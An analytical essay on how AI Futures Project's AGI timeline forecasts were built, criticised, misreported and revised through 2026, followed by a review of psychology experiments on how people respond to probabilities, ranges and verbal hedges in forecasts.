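The group paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and published a full reply later in the year. According to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, fixing everything that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out moved the time horizon model's median for a superhuman coder, with Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029. Lifland's own median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 in July, partly because of these corrections and partly because METR found that AI had slowed experienced developers down.

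In the same response, the group still disagreed with most of the criticisms and denied that the mistakes made the model bad. It argued that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes with a model are better than vibes alone.

This is often true. Writing a model down forces a forecaster to state assumptions that other people can criticize, and titotal could find the problem with α only because Lifland and Jurkovic had published their code. But a model helps less if it gives nearly the same answer whatever the evidence, and it can make a guess look better supported than it is. titotal was right about the curve, but correcting it still left 2027 possible, as the group said, because a median of November 2029 leaves considerable probability for earlier dates.

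titotal declined to offer a better forecast and recommended plans that would work over a very wide range of dates. That is good advice for anyone who can follow it. As one reader of the critique objected, though, people still have to choose a period to plan for, and titotal hadn't given them a better model for choosing it.

### The winter of 2025–26

In December 2025 the group replaced both models with the AI Futures Model. The new model ties the time horizon to effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, instead of extending it by calendar date. Progress can therefore slow if companies can't keep increasing their spending as quickly, or speed up if AI does more of the research. The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old ones. AI Futures Project attributed the later date mainly to better modelling of how AI speeds up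 AI research, and the new model assumed smaller speed-ups before coding was fully automated.

Newspapers reported a retreat, as in the Guardian's headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In January 2026 AI Futures Project published a list of mistakes in this coverage, along with its forecasters' past and current numbers. The table shows the forecasts for AGI. The January figure for Kokotajlo's most likely year comes from Ord's reading of his distribution.

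| | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year | 2027 | 2028 | about 1 year later |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2½ years later |
| Lifland's median | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3½ years later |

Each row compares a number with an earlier number of the same kind from the same person. According to the group, the Washington Post instead compared the most likely year given in 2025 with Kokotajlo's new median. Moving from 2027 in the first row to December 2030 in the second makes the change look like about three and a half years, a year more than his median moved.

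The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror also mistook the dates shown on the new model's website for Kokotajlo's opinion. The site used Lifland's inputs by default, and Lifland expected AGI considerably later than Kokotajlo did. Anyone who compared Kokotajlo's 2027 with Lifland's January 2035 could easily mistake the difference between the two forecasters for a delay of seven and a half years, more than twice as long as either had moved his own forecast.

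The website's dates came from setting every input to its median value and were not Lifland's median dates. This method can give a result quite different from the median of many simulations.

Some coverage also implied that the group had been confident about 2027. The business magazine Inc wrote in its headline that Kokotajlo predicted AI "Would End Humanity in 2027". In *AI 2027*, that happens in 2030, and only in one of the two endings.

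The newspapers were right about the direction, since both medians had moved later by years. The group acknowledged that it shared the blame. By the time the December model came out, the scenario's introduction explained that 2027 had been the mode but described the medians only as "somewhat longer", so a journalist who wanted to compare medians would have had to search for the old ones. An explanation at the top left of the website identified whose inputs the site was using, but the group changed the default to Kokotajlo's after the articles appeared.

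### How the dates moved

The group's January list goes back to 2018, when Kokotajlo's median was about 2070. Some of the older entries are rough because the forecasters were answering differently worded questions. The last row subtracts a year and a half because both forecasters said their medians had moved by that much.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
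|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's change in August 2025 followed a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that there had been good arguments for expecting very fast progress that year, perhaps enough for AI to complete eight-hour tasks half of the time by August. Instead, this time horizon had doubled about every 135 days, faster than the historical rate of about every 210 days but without any very large jumps.

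Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also scored the scenario itself in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, and found that measurable progress had gone at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the scenario's 2027 events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The 65% figure averages very different measures, including benchmark scores and data-centre construction. One critic pointed out that, on their own figures, the speed-up from using AI was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. More data raised the overall figure to about 75% in July and 70–90% in August.

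In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues began to move their dates earlier. They now focused on the Automated Coder (AC), an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo moved his median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

New data from METR accounted for much of this. Kokotajlo had thought the time horizon was doubling every five and a half months, and now thought it was doubling every four. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

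On a simple exponential, lowering the requirement saves 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate. AI could then do tasks that take 1.5 hours. Going from there to a year of work takes about ten doublings, and shortening each by a month and a half saves more than a year. So most of the change came from measurements, but a substantial part came from one person's impression of a new model.

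### From time horizons to coding uplift

By August 2026 the group had lost some confidence in time horizons. Nobody knew how long a time horizon AC would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people still disagreed about the shape of the curve. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* therefore introduced a forecast based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies.

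An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simple version of the method assumes that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. If U is the uplift now, A is the uplift that corresponds to AC, and D is the doubling time, AC arrives after

D × log₂((A − 1)/(U − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time and 20 at AC, with the amount above 1 doubling every five months. Growing that amount from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. On these estimates, AC would arrive in May 2028.

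The formula makes it easy to see which number matters. The table keeps Kokotajlo's other two estimates and changes only the present uplift.

| Present uplift | Where it comes from | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study, and roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's central estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 | September 2027 |

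An error that looks serious, such as mistaking an uplift of 1.04 for one of 2, changes the date by about two years. Small changes in the shape of the time-horizon curve could move the date by much more, so the new method is an improvement.

The estimate depends on workers' reports of their own speed, which are unreliable. Kokotajlo replies that a constant bias wouldn't affect the doubling time. Reported uplift in Anthropic's surveys had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the amount above 1 had doubled more than three times. If staff always report twice the true amount, the number of doublings is the same. The estimate would be wrong only if they had begun to exaggerate more. Kokotajlo still chose a longer doubling time than the surveys suggested, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

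The group also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates for AC, and the group called this "somewhat encouraging". The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods measure different results of the same progress and the same people chose the inputs.

The forecasters combined the methods and made their own adjustments, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

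| Forecaster | 10% chance of AC by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three largely agree about how soon AC could come, with 10% dates within five months of one another. They differ much more on how late it could come, and Lifland's 90% date is forty years after Kokotajlo's.

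### November 2026: a surprise for the model

Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues worked out from it that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August models, the most aggressive one, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

The group now focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that a company would rather have alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, all six forecasters thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

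They used several methods:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
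| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last method is called conditioning. Each simulation from Kokotajlo's version of the model uses different values for the uncertain inputs. AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times or more by November 2026 in fewer than 4% of the simulations. The group keeps only the simulations that fit METR's estimate and looks at what happens next. In half of those, SAR arrives by February 2027.

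The result depends on which conditions the simulations must meet. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, SAR came later, because this removed many simulations that had reached a speed-up of 1.7 times by growing even more steeply.

Conditioning on an observation works well if the model is basically right and only its inputs are uncertain. But an observation that had less than a 4% chance under the model is evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose the forecasters had been 80% confident in the model's structure and thought that a speed-up this large had a 30% chance if the structure was wrong. After the observation, their confidence should fall to 0.8 × 4% divided by (0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 30%), or about 35%. The simulations that matched the observation would then probably come from a faulty model that got one number right by chance.

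METR's estimate could also be too high. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3, but the conditioning treats 1.7 as known. Suppose METR was five times as likely to report what it did if the true AI-driven speed-up was at least 1.7 as it was if the speed-up was smaller. The chance that the speed-up really was that large would then rise from 4% to only about 17%. To accept 1.7, the forecasters had to trust METR much more than their own model.

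They acknowledged this, looked for reasons why the model had been wrong, reached no firm conclusions, and treated its answer of February 2027 as one piece of evidence among several. Their final forecasts were closer to the results of the simple methods. That is sensible, but those methods aren't independent either, since several depend on what Anthropic or its staff reported about the same few months.

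The November update had a less careful title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Readers who saw only the title would have missed the condition and the 35–65% range, much as readers of the 2025 scenario had missed the footnote.

### Objections to the November forecast

Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the probability of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thought many people were making the change months late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing rapid progress.

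Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected most to the step from SAR to TED-AI. People with long timelines usually doubt that automating AI research would quickly produce AI that is better at everything else. That may require data from other fields, which takes companies time to collect. METR measured progress in AI research, so its finding is much better evidence for an early SAR than for an early TED-AI.

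Tadepalli also doubted that AI had caused most of the speed-up. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as a large cause, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli used a model by Greenblatt to calculate that experimental computing power at twice its usual level would by itself speed up progress by a factor of 1.24.

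He also found the staff reports implausible. He calculated that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the typical answer implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. But OpenAI had asked what the researchers would give up to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2, an earlier model, so the answer leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed.

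The blogger nostalgebraist suggested another cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale training in step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. METR may therefore have measured the same one-time gain reaching a second company later. If so, the conditioned simulations are the wrong ones to keep, because in all of them the speed-up comes from AI doing research and continually reinforces itself.

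Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the time horizons in *AI 2027* with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the scenario's time horizons were more than a hundred times as long as those the companies found on their own research tasks. The comparison shows that a long time horizon on tests may reveal little about automating research, which supports the group's decision in August to rely less on time horizons. It doesn't show that the scenario was wrong about METR's measure, because real work is messier than METR's tests.

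### Good practice or moving the date?

A forecast that moves from 2027 to 2030 and back to 2027 is easy to ridicule, and a group that keeps changing its dates might seem impossible to prove wrong.

Forecasters who take evidence seriously have to revise their forecasts, however. A 20% chance that something will happen by a certain date must eventually become 0% or 100%. If a forecaster uses evidence correctly, the squares of the changes along the way should add up, on average, to p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast. For a first forecast of 20%, this is 0.16. A jump from 20% to 50% contributes 0.09, more than half of that total. One such jump is normal, but several in opposite directions would suggest that the forecaster was overreacting.

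Good forecasters also can't predict which way they will next revise a probability, because if they could, they would already have revised it. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031. Kokotajlo's median then moved later four times in the year to January 2026, and his dates moved earlier in each of the next three updates. Some runs of revisions in one direction happen by chance, and a median tends to drift later whenever time passes without AGI. Even so, Lifland's long run suggests that he reacted too slowly, which was also Mowshowitz's complaint about other people.

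The charge of moving the date is unfair because the group neither hid its old forecasts nor moved them only in the convenient direction. It published its past medians, including the embarrassing ones, and reported that its own model had given METR's finding less than a 4% chance. In 2025 it moved its dates away from the 2027 of the scenario's title, although 2027 would have been easier to defend at the time.

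The group's changes of milestone and method are a better reason for complaint. It has emphasised the superhuman coder, then AC, then SAR, and has moved from time horizons to uplift to several quick extrapolations. Each change had a good reason, but together they make it hard to follow any one forecast over time. The group could publish the probability of TED-AI before 2028 and before 2030 in every update, whichever milestone it is emphasising.

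The November forecasts will soon be easier to judge. If 2027 ends without SAR and without a substantial slowdown, all six forecasters will have given more than 50% to something that didn't happen. Their TED-AI forecasts are safer, because a forecast of 35% would get a Brier score of 0.42 if TED-AI arrives in time and 0.12 if it doesn't, and neither score is very bad. A partial slowdown would make the forecasts harder to score, because the forecasters haven't defined "substantial". They also want the no-slowdown condition to fail, since the same update calls for an industry-wide pause.

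## Experiments on how people receive uncertain forecasts

A forecaster who publishes a range of dates may lose the audience to someone who confidently names a single year. Psychologists have studied whether hedging reduces trust in forecasters, mostly with official statistics and predictions about sport or share prices. Very few experiments have used forecasts about AI.

### Confident advisers and uncertain advice

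The psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone found some support for the worry. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), they describe three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who gave the chance that various shares would rise in value. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident, giving more extreme probabilities. Both picked the right direction equally often, but two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001).

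The students assumed that the more confident adviser knew more, and in the last experiment they also thought this adviser had been right more often. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic. It can lead people to hire the worse forecaster. Suppose both advisers pick the right direction for 70% of the shares, but one always claims to be 70% sure and the other 90% sure. Their average Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.25, so the overconfident adviser does no better than someone who answers 50% every time.

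Both of these advisers gave probabilities, so the experiments compared high probabilities with moderate ones. They didn't test whether people would prefer an adviser who just said what would happen, without giving a probability.

Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons tested this in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018) distinguishes an adviser who sounds unsure from one who confidently describes an uncertain event. In six of the studies, people recruited online predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games, with advice based on betting markets. The researchers varied whether the adviser began with "I am not sure, but" and, separately, whether the advice itself was certain or uncertain.

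*Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post by an academic who produces population projections for local councils, quotes the results for each wording.

| Wording | How participants rated it |
|---|---|
| "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" | Better than "The Chicago Cubs will win" |
| "There is about a 57% chance" | Better |
| "I am X% confident" | About the same |
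| "will probably win" | Worse |
| "I am not sure, but" | Worse than the same advice without it |

Participants also did not object to ranges. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives the example of a forecast that two basketball teams would score "between 197 and 217 points".

In a later study, participants chose between an adviser who gave a rough percentage and one who sounded certain. The second adviser was chosen by 82.4% of participants when giving the percentage, compared with 16.2% when sounding certain. More than four in five therefore preferred the percentage in both cases.

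These results are compatible with the confidence heuristic, because participants liked uncertain advice more when the probability was larger. People seem happy to hear a probability but are less impressed by one close to 50%. This could affect how an AI forecaster phrases a number. Kokotajlo's 27% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2028 could also be stated as a 73% chance that it won't have arrived by then, and a forecaster who gives the larger number may sound more expert.

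"I am 57% confident" may have done worse than "there is a 57% chance" because it draws attention to the speaker. A later paper, *“I am certain” is less credible than “It is certain”* (2024), reports a similar difference between personal and impersonal wording.

Audiences also differ in how they respond to confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was fairly certain. Price and Stone had found that students who enjoy hard thinking were, if anything, more drawn to the overconfident adviser. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because someone can enjoy hard thinking without stopping to question a first impression. But forecasters can't assume that an intelligent audience will prefer moderately confident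 forecasts.

### Does a range make people ignore the forecast?

People might approve of a forecast that gives an honest range but still ignore it. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) examined this in 12 studies with 17,615 participants, reported in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*. In most of the studies, participants predicted a number, such as the total points in an American football game, and then saw a statistical model's best guess. Half also saw an interval, such as a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60 points when the best guess was 45. All participants then chose whether to submit their own number or the model's, and earned a bonus if it was accurate.

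Adding the interval made people about 3 percentage points more likely to use the model's number. The effect went in this direction in nine of the ten sports studies, but was statistically significant in only five. It didn't depend on whether the interval covered 75% or 95% of the probability. The gain is small, but it is good evidence that including a reasonable range doesn't make people less willing to use a forecast.

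The ranges for human-level AI are much wider. An interval of 30 to 60 points still helps someone guess a football score, but Kokotajlo's 80% interval spanned more than two decades and Ord's almost a century. Readers may decide that such a wide forecast is useless, as Ord's imaginary policymaker did.

### Ranges and verbal caveats in the news

Journalists often have to choose between printing a range and adding a vague warning. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared these options in four online experiments with 4,249 people, then in a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

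In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some participants saw only this number, some also saw a minimum of 1,413,000 and a maximum of 1,555,000, and the rest read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The verbal caveat reduced trust in the number and in the people who wrote the report, while the range had no significant effect on either.

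The table combines the four online experiments and gives the effect of each kind of hedge in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

| Effect on | Range beside the estimate | Explicit verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |

An effect of 0.15 is hard to notice. If we picked one reader of each version at random, the one who saw no range would trust the number more about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the range made no difference. The same comparison for the verbal caveat gives about 65%.

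In the unemployment experiment that tested the most formats, a range printed alone reduced trust in the number, but a range printed beside the best estimate did not. Neither did the word "estimated", apparently because readers didn't notice that it meant anything. A forecaster who writes "an estimated 2030" may therefore think they have hedged the date when readers haven't noticed the hedge.

Making the range wider or narrower had little effect, perhaps because readers couldn't tell what counted as wide. In the BBC experiment, some readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. They thought the figure less certain than other readers did, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much.

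"Somewhat higher or lower" contains less information than a minimum and a maximum, so readers may reasonably trust it less for that reason, and not only because it uses words instead of numbers. The experiments also concerned present or past facts, such as how many people were out of work. People already expect the future to be uncertain, so a range around a forecast may surprise them less.

The evidence on forecasts is mixed. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. Gaertig and Simmons also used a forecast of COVID-19 deaths, in a study of 3,622 people, and found that participants relied on it no less when it was given as a range. The first study measured trust in scientists and the second measured use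 of the forecast, and someone can use a forecast because it is the best one available while still trusting scientists less.

### How readers turn words into numbers

Writers and readers can also attach different probabilities to the same verbal hedge. In 1951, Sherman Kent was helping to run the CIA's Office of National Estimates when it reported that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was "a serious possibility". Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department official asked him what odds this meant. Kent had meant about 65%, but the official and his colleagues had assumed something much lower.

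Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the report. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, even though they were professionals who had agreed on the wording together. This was an informal poll of a few colleagues, not an experiment. David Wark later surveyed readers and writers of intelligence reports for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* and found general agreement about "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other terms.

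Kent proposed fixed meanings for five expressions:

| Expression | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% |
| Probable | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% |

Kent reserved "possible", "may" and "could" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and he wanted writers to stop strengthening them with words like "serious". By these rules, Amodei's "almost certainly no later than 2030" means a chance of at least 87%, and his "possibly by 2026 or 2027" gives no odds. Kent hoped that readers would come to take "we expect", the phrase in Anthropic's blog post, to mean "probable". His table has no expression for a 15% chance.

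Kent never got his colleagues to adopt the scheme. Some of them, whom he called the "poets", thought it gave language false precision. They also warned him that many readers were poets too, and would miss the exact meaning however carefully he wrote. Organisations that have since adopted official scales define the same word differently. In the scales compared in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 60–90% to NATO.

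David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, has tested whether the public understands the IPCC's scale. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, used 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. According to Fordham University, more than 11,000 volunteers read eight sentences from IPCC reports and gave the probability they thought each expressed.

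The IPCC uses "very likely" for a chance of at least 90%, but the vast majority of participants took it to mean around 70%. They also read terms for low probabilities as closer to 50% than the scientists meant. A related experiment by Budescu's group found that people's interpretations varied with their ideology and views on climate change.

Printing the numbers beside the words helped considerably. For the most extreme terms, it doubled the share of interpretations that fitted the IPCC's definitions. But only a small minority had read "very likely" correctly without the numbers, so doubling that share could still leave many people misreading it.

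The numbers also have to be in the sentence for readers to understand the terms well. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por) describes an earlier American experiment in which some participants could consult a table of definitions whenever they liked. These participants understood the terms less well than those who saw "very likely" with "90% chance or greater" printed after it. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) found a similar result with 924 people and the terms used by American intelligence agencies. Only numbers in brackets in the text made a substantial difference. Putting the medians of *AI 2027* in a footnote was likely to fail for the same reason.

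### What "a substantial chance" tells a reader

Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote in 2012 that there was "a substantial chance" of human-level AI before 2100. Surveys of similar phrases give a rough idea of how readers would interpret this phrase. An article by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin, which Collins discusses in *Words of estimative probability*, includes a survey of 1,700 people. *Words or Numbers?* (1989) asked doctors to imagine describing the risk of a side effect to a patient.

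| Phrase | Who answered | What they took it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Serious possibility" | Kent's colleagues | 20–80% |
| "Real possibility" | 1,700 people | 20–80%, for nine answers in ten |
| "Reasonable chance" | 56 general practitioners | A median of 50% |

Adam Kucharski collected a larger set of answers through an online quiz. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, counts 98,306 answers to its questions about the probability expressed by 19 phrases. Kucharski (2026), in the notes to the data in *CAPphrase*, mentions "might happen" as a phrase that people interpret in very different ways. This supports the complaint from the reader of Muehlhauser and Salamon's draft that "may" told them almost nothing.

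Readers therefore probably take "a substantial chance" to mean anything from 20% to 80%, with many somewhere near the middle. Muehlhauser and Salamon, who used the phrase, had argued separately that nobody should give a probability below 10% or above 90%, so the phrase narrows that range only slightly.

The confusion grows when a forecast contains two such phrases, as Muehlhauser and Salamon's did. If readers also take "a good chance" of an intelligence explosion to mean anything from 20% to 80%, the chance that AI arrives this century and leads to one could be anywhere from 4% (20% × 20%) to 64% (80% × 80%). Muehlhauser and Salamon could have avoided most of this confusion by adding a range in brackets, such as "a substantial chance (30–70%)", without claiming to know the probability precisely.

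### An experiment with AI dates

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran one of the few experiments that vary the date of an AI forecast, a survey of 2,440 American adults reported in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). A control group saw no forecast. The other participants read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, with "transformative AI" arriving in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, the survey took place in March 2024 and the professions included software engineering, teaching and nursing.

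Earlier dates generally did not make people more worried or more willing to support a government response, although Menon and Zhang had expected them to. They did not increase concern about job loss, or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or job retraining. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the control group was, but no more likely to support any of the policies.

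A forecast of 2060 caused more worry about job loss within the next ten years than a forecast of 2026 did, according to ScienceBlog. This is surprising, because a later date is a reason to worry less about the next ten years. Menon and Zhang suspect many people found 2026 too soon to be believable. The participants may also have reacted mainly to the idea of AI taking jobs and paid little attention to the year. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a press release about the same experiment, reports instead that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which doesn't fit the paper's own summary.

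If the experiment's four groups were the same size, each had about 610 people, enough to detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations most of the time. The experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one van der Bles and colleagues found for numerical ranges.

Public opinion may also have changed since March 2024. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average American worker estimated a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. People who already believe this might find an early date more credible than Menon and Zhang's participants did.

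Menon and Zhang didn't vary who made the forecast or how confidently. Their experiment didn't compare "2030" with "a 50% chance by 2030, and an 80% chance of between 2027 and 2050", so the effect of hedging an AI date has to be inferred from research on other subjects. Some of that research probably applies. Immigration figures are contested, as AI forecasts are, and when van der Bles and colleagues put a range around them, people who favoured immigration and people who opposed it reacted in much the same way. Verbal hedges are riskier, because people's opinions about climate change affected how they interpreted the IPCC's probability terms.

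It is much less clear how people react when the person hedging has an interest in the outcome. The sports advisers gained nothing if participants believed them, and the unemployment figures came from an official report. When the head of an AI company hedges a date, one reader may take it as honesty and another as a way to attract investment without risking being wrong.

### Once the outcome is known

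Gaertig and Simmons cite earlier research in which people preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when they couldn't easily find out who had been accurate. This gives overconfident AI forecasters an advantage, because audiences usually judge AI forecasts long before anyone can check them. A prediction of human-level AI in 2045, for example, may go unchecked for nearly two decades.

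Showing people a forecaster's record doesn't seem to make them find ranges less persuasive. In three of their baseball studies, Gaertig and Simmons showed a random half of participants the adviser's forecasts for earlier games beside the results. The researchers thought a range might become less persuasive once people had seen some results fall outside it, as about one in ten do with a 90% interval. But the effect of adding a range didn't depend on whether people had seen the record. In one study, with 1,076 participants, seeing the record made people 9 percentage points more likely to use the model's forecast. They may simply have learned from the earlier games how many hits to expect.

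Forecasts of a single event are harder to judge fairly. If a forecaster gives something a 30% chance and it happens, many people will say the forecaster was wrong. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner call this mistake the "wrong side of maybe" fallacy in their 2015 book *Superforecasting*. People treat any probability above 50% as a prediction that the event will happen, and anything below 50% as a prediction that it won't.

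This way of judging ignores most of what the forecaster said. When the event happens, a forecast of 30% gets a Brier score of 0.49 and a forecast of 5% gets a worse score, 0.90. The first forecaster thought the event was six times as likely as the second did, but an audience that counts only hits and misses will count both forecasts as misses. Price and Stone's students similarly judged advisers partly by how often they seemed to have been right.

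Good forecasters will also quite often see the outcome they thought less likely happen. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives ten unrelated events a 30% chance each should expect about three to happen, and has a 97% chance of seeing at least one. If none happened, the forecaster's probabilities were probably too high.

An audience can't see this pattern with human-level AI, because there will be only one arrival date to check. If TED-AI arrives in 2028, people may remember that Kokotajlo's median in January 2026 was December 2030 and call him wrong, even though he thought 2028 was the most likely year. If it arrives in 2032, they may call him wrong because he had originally named 2027.
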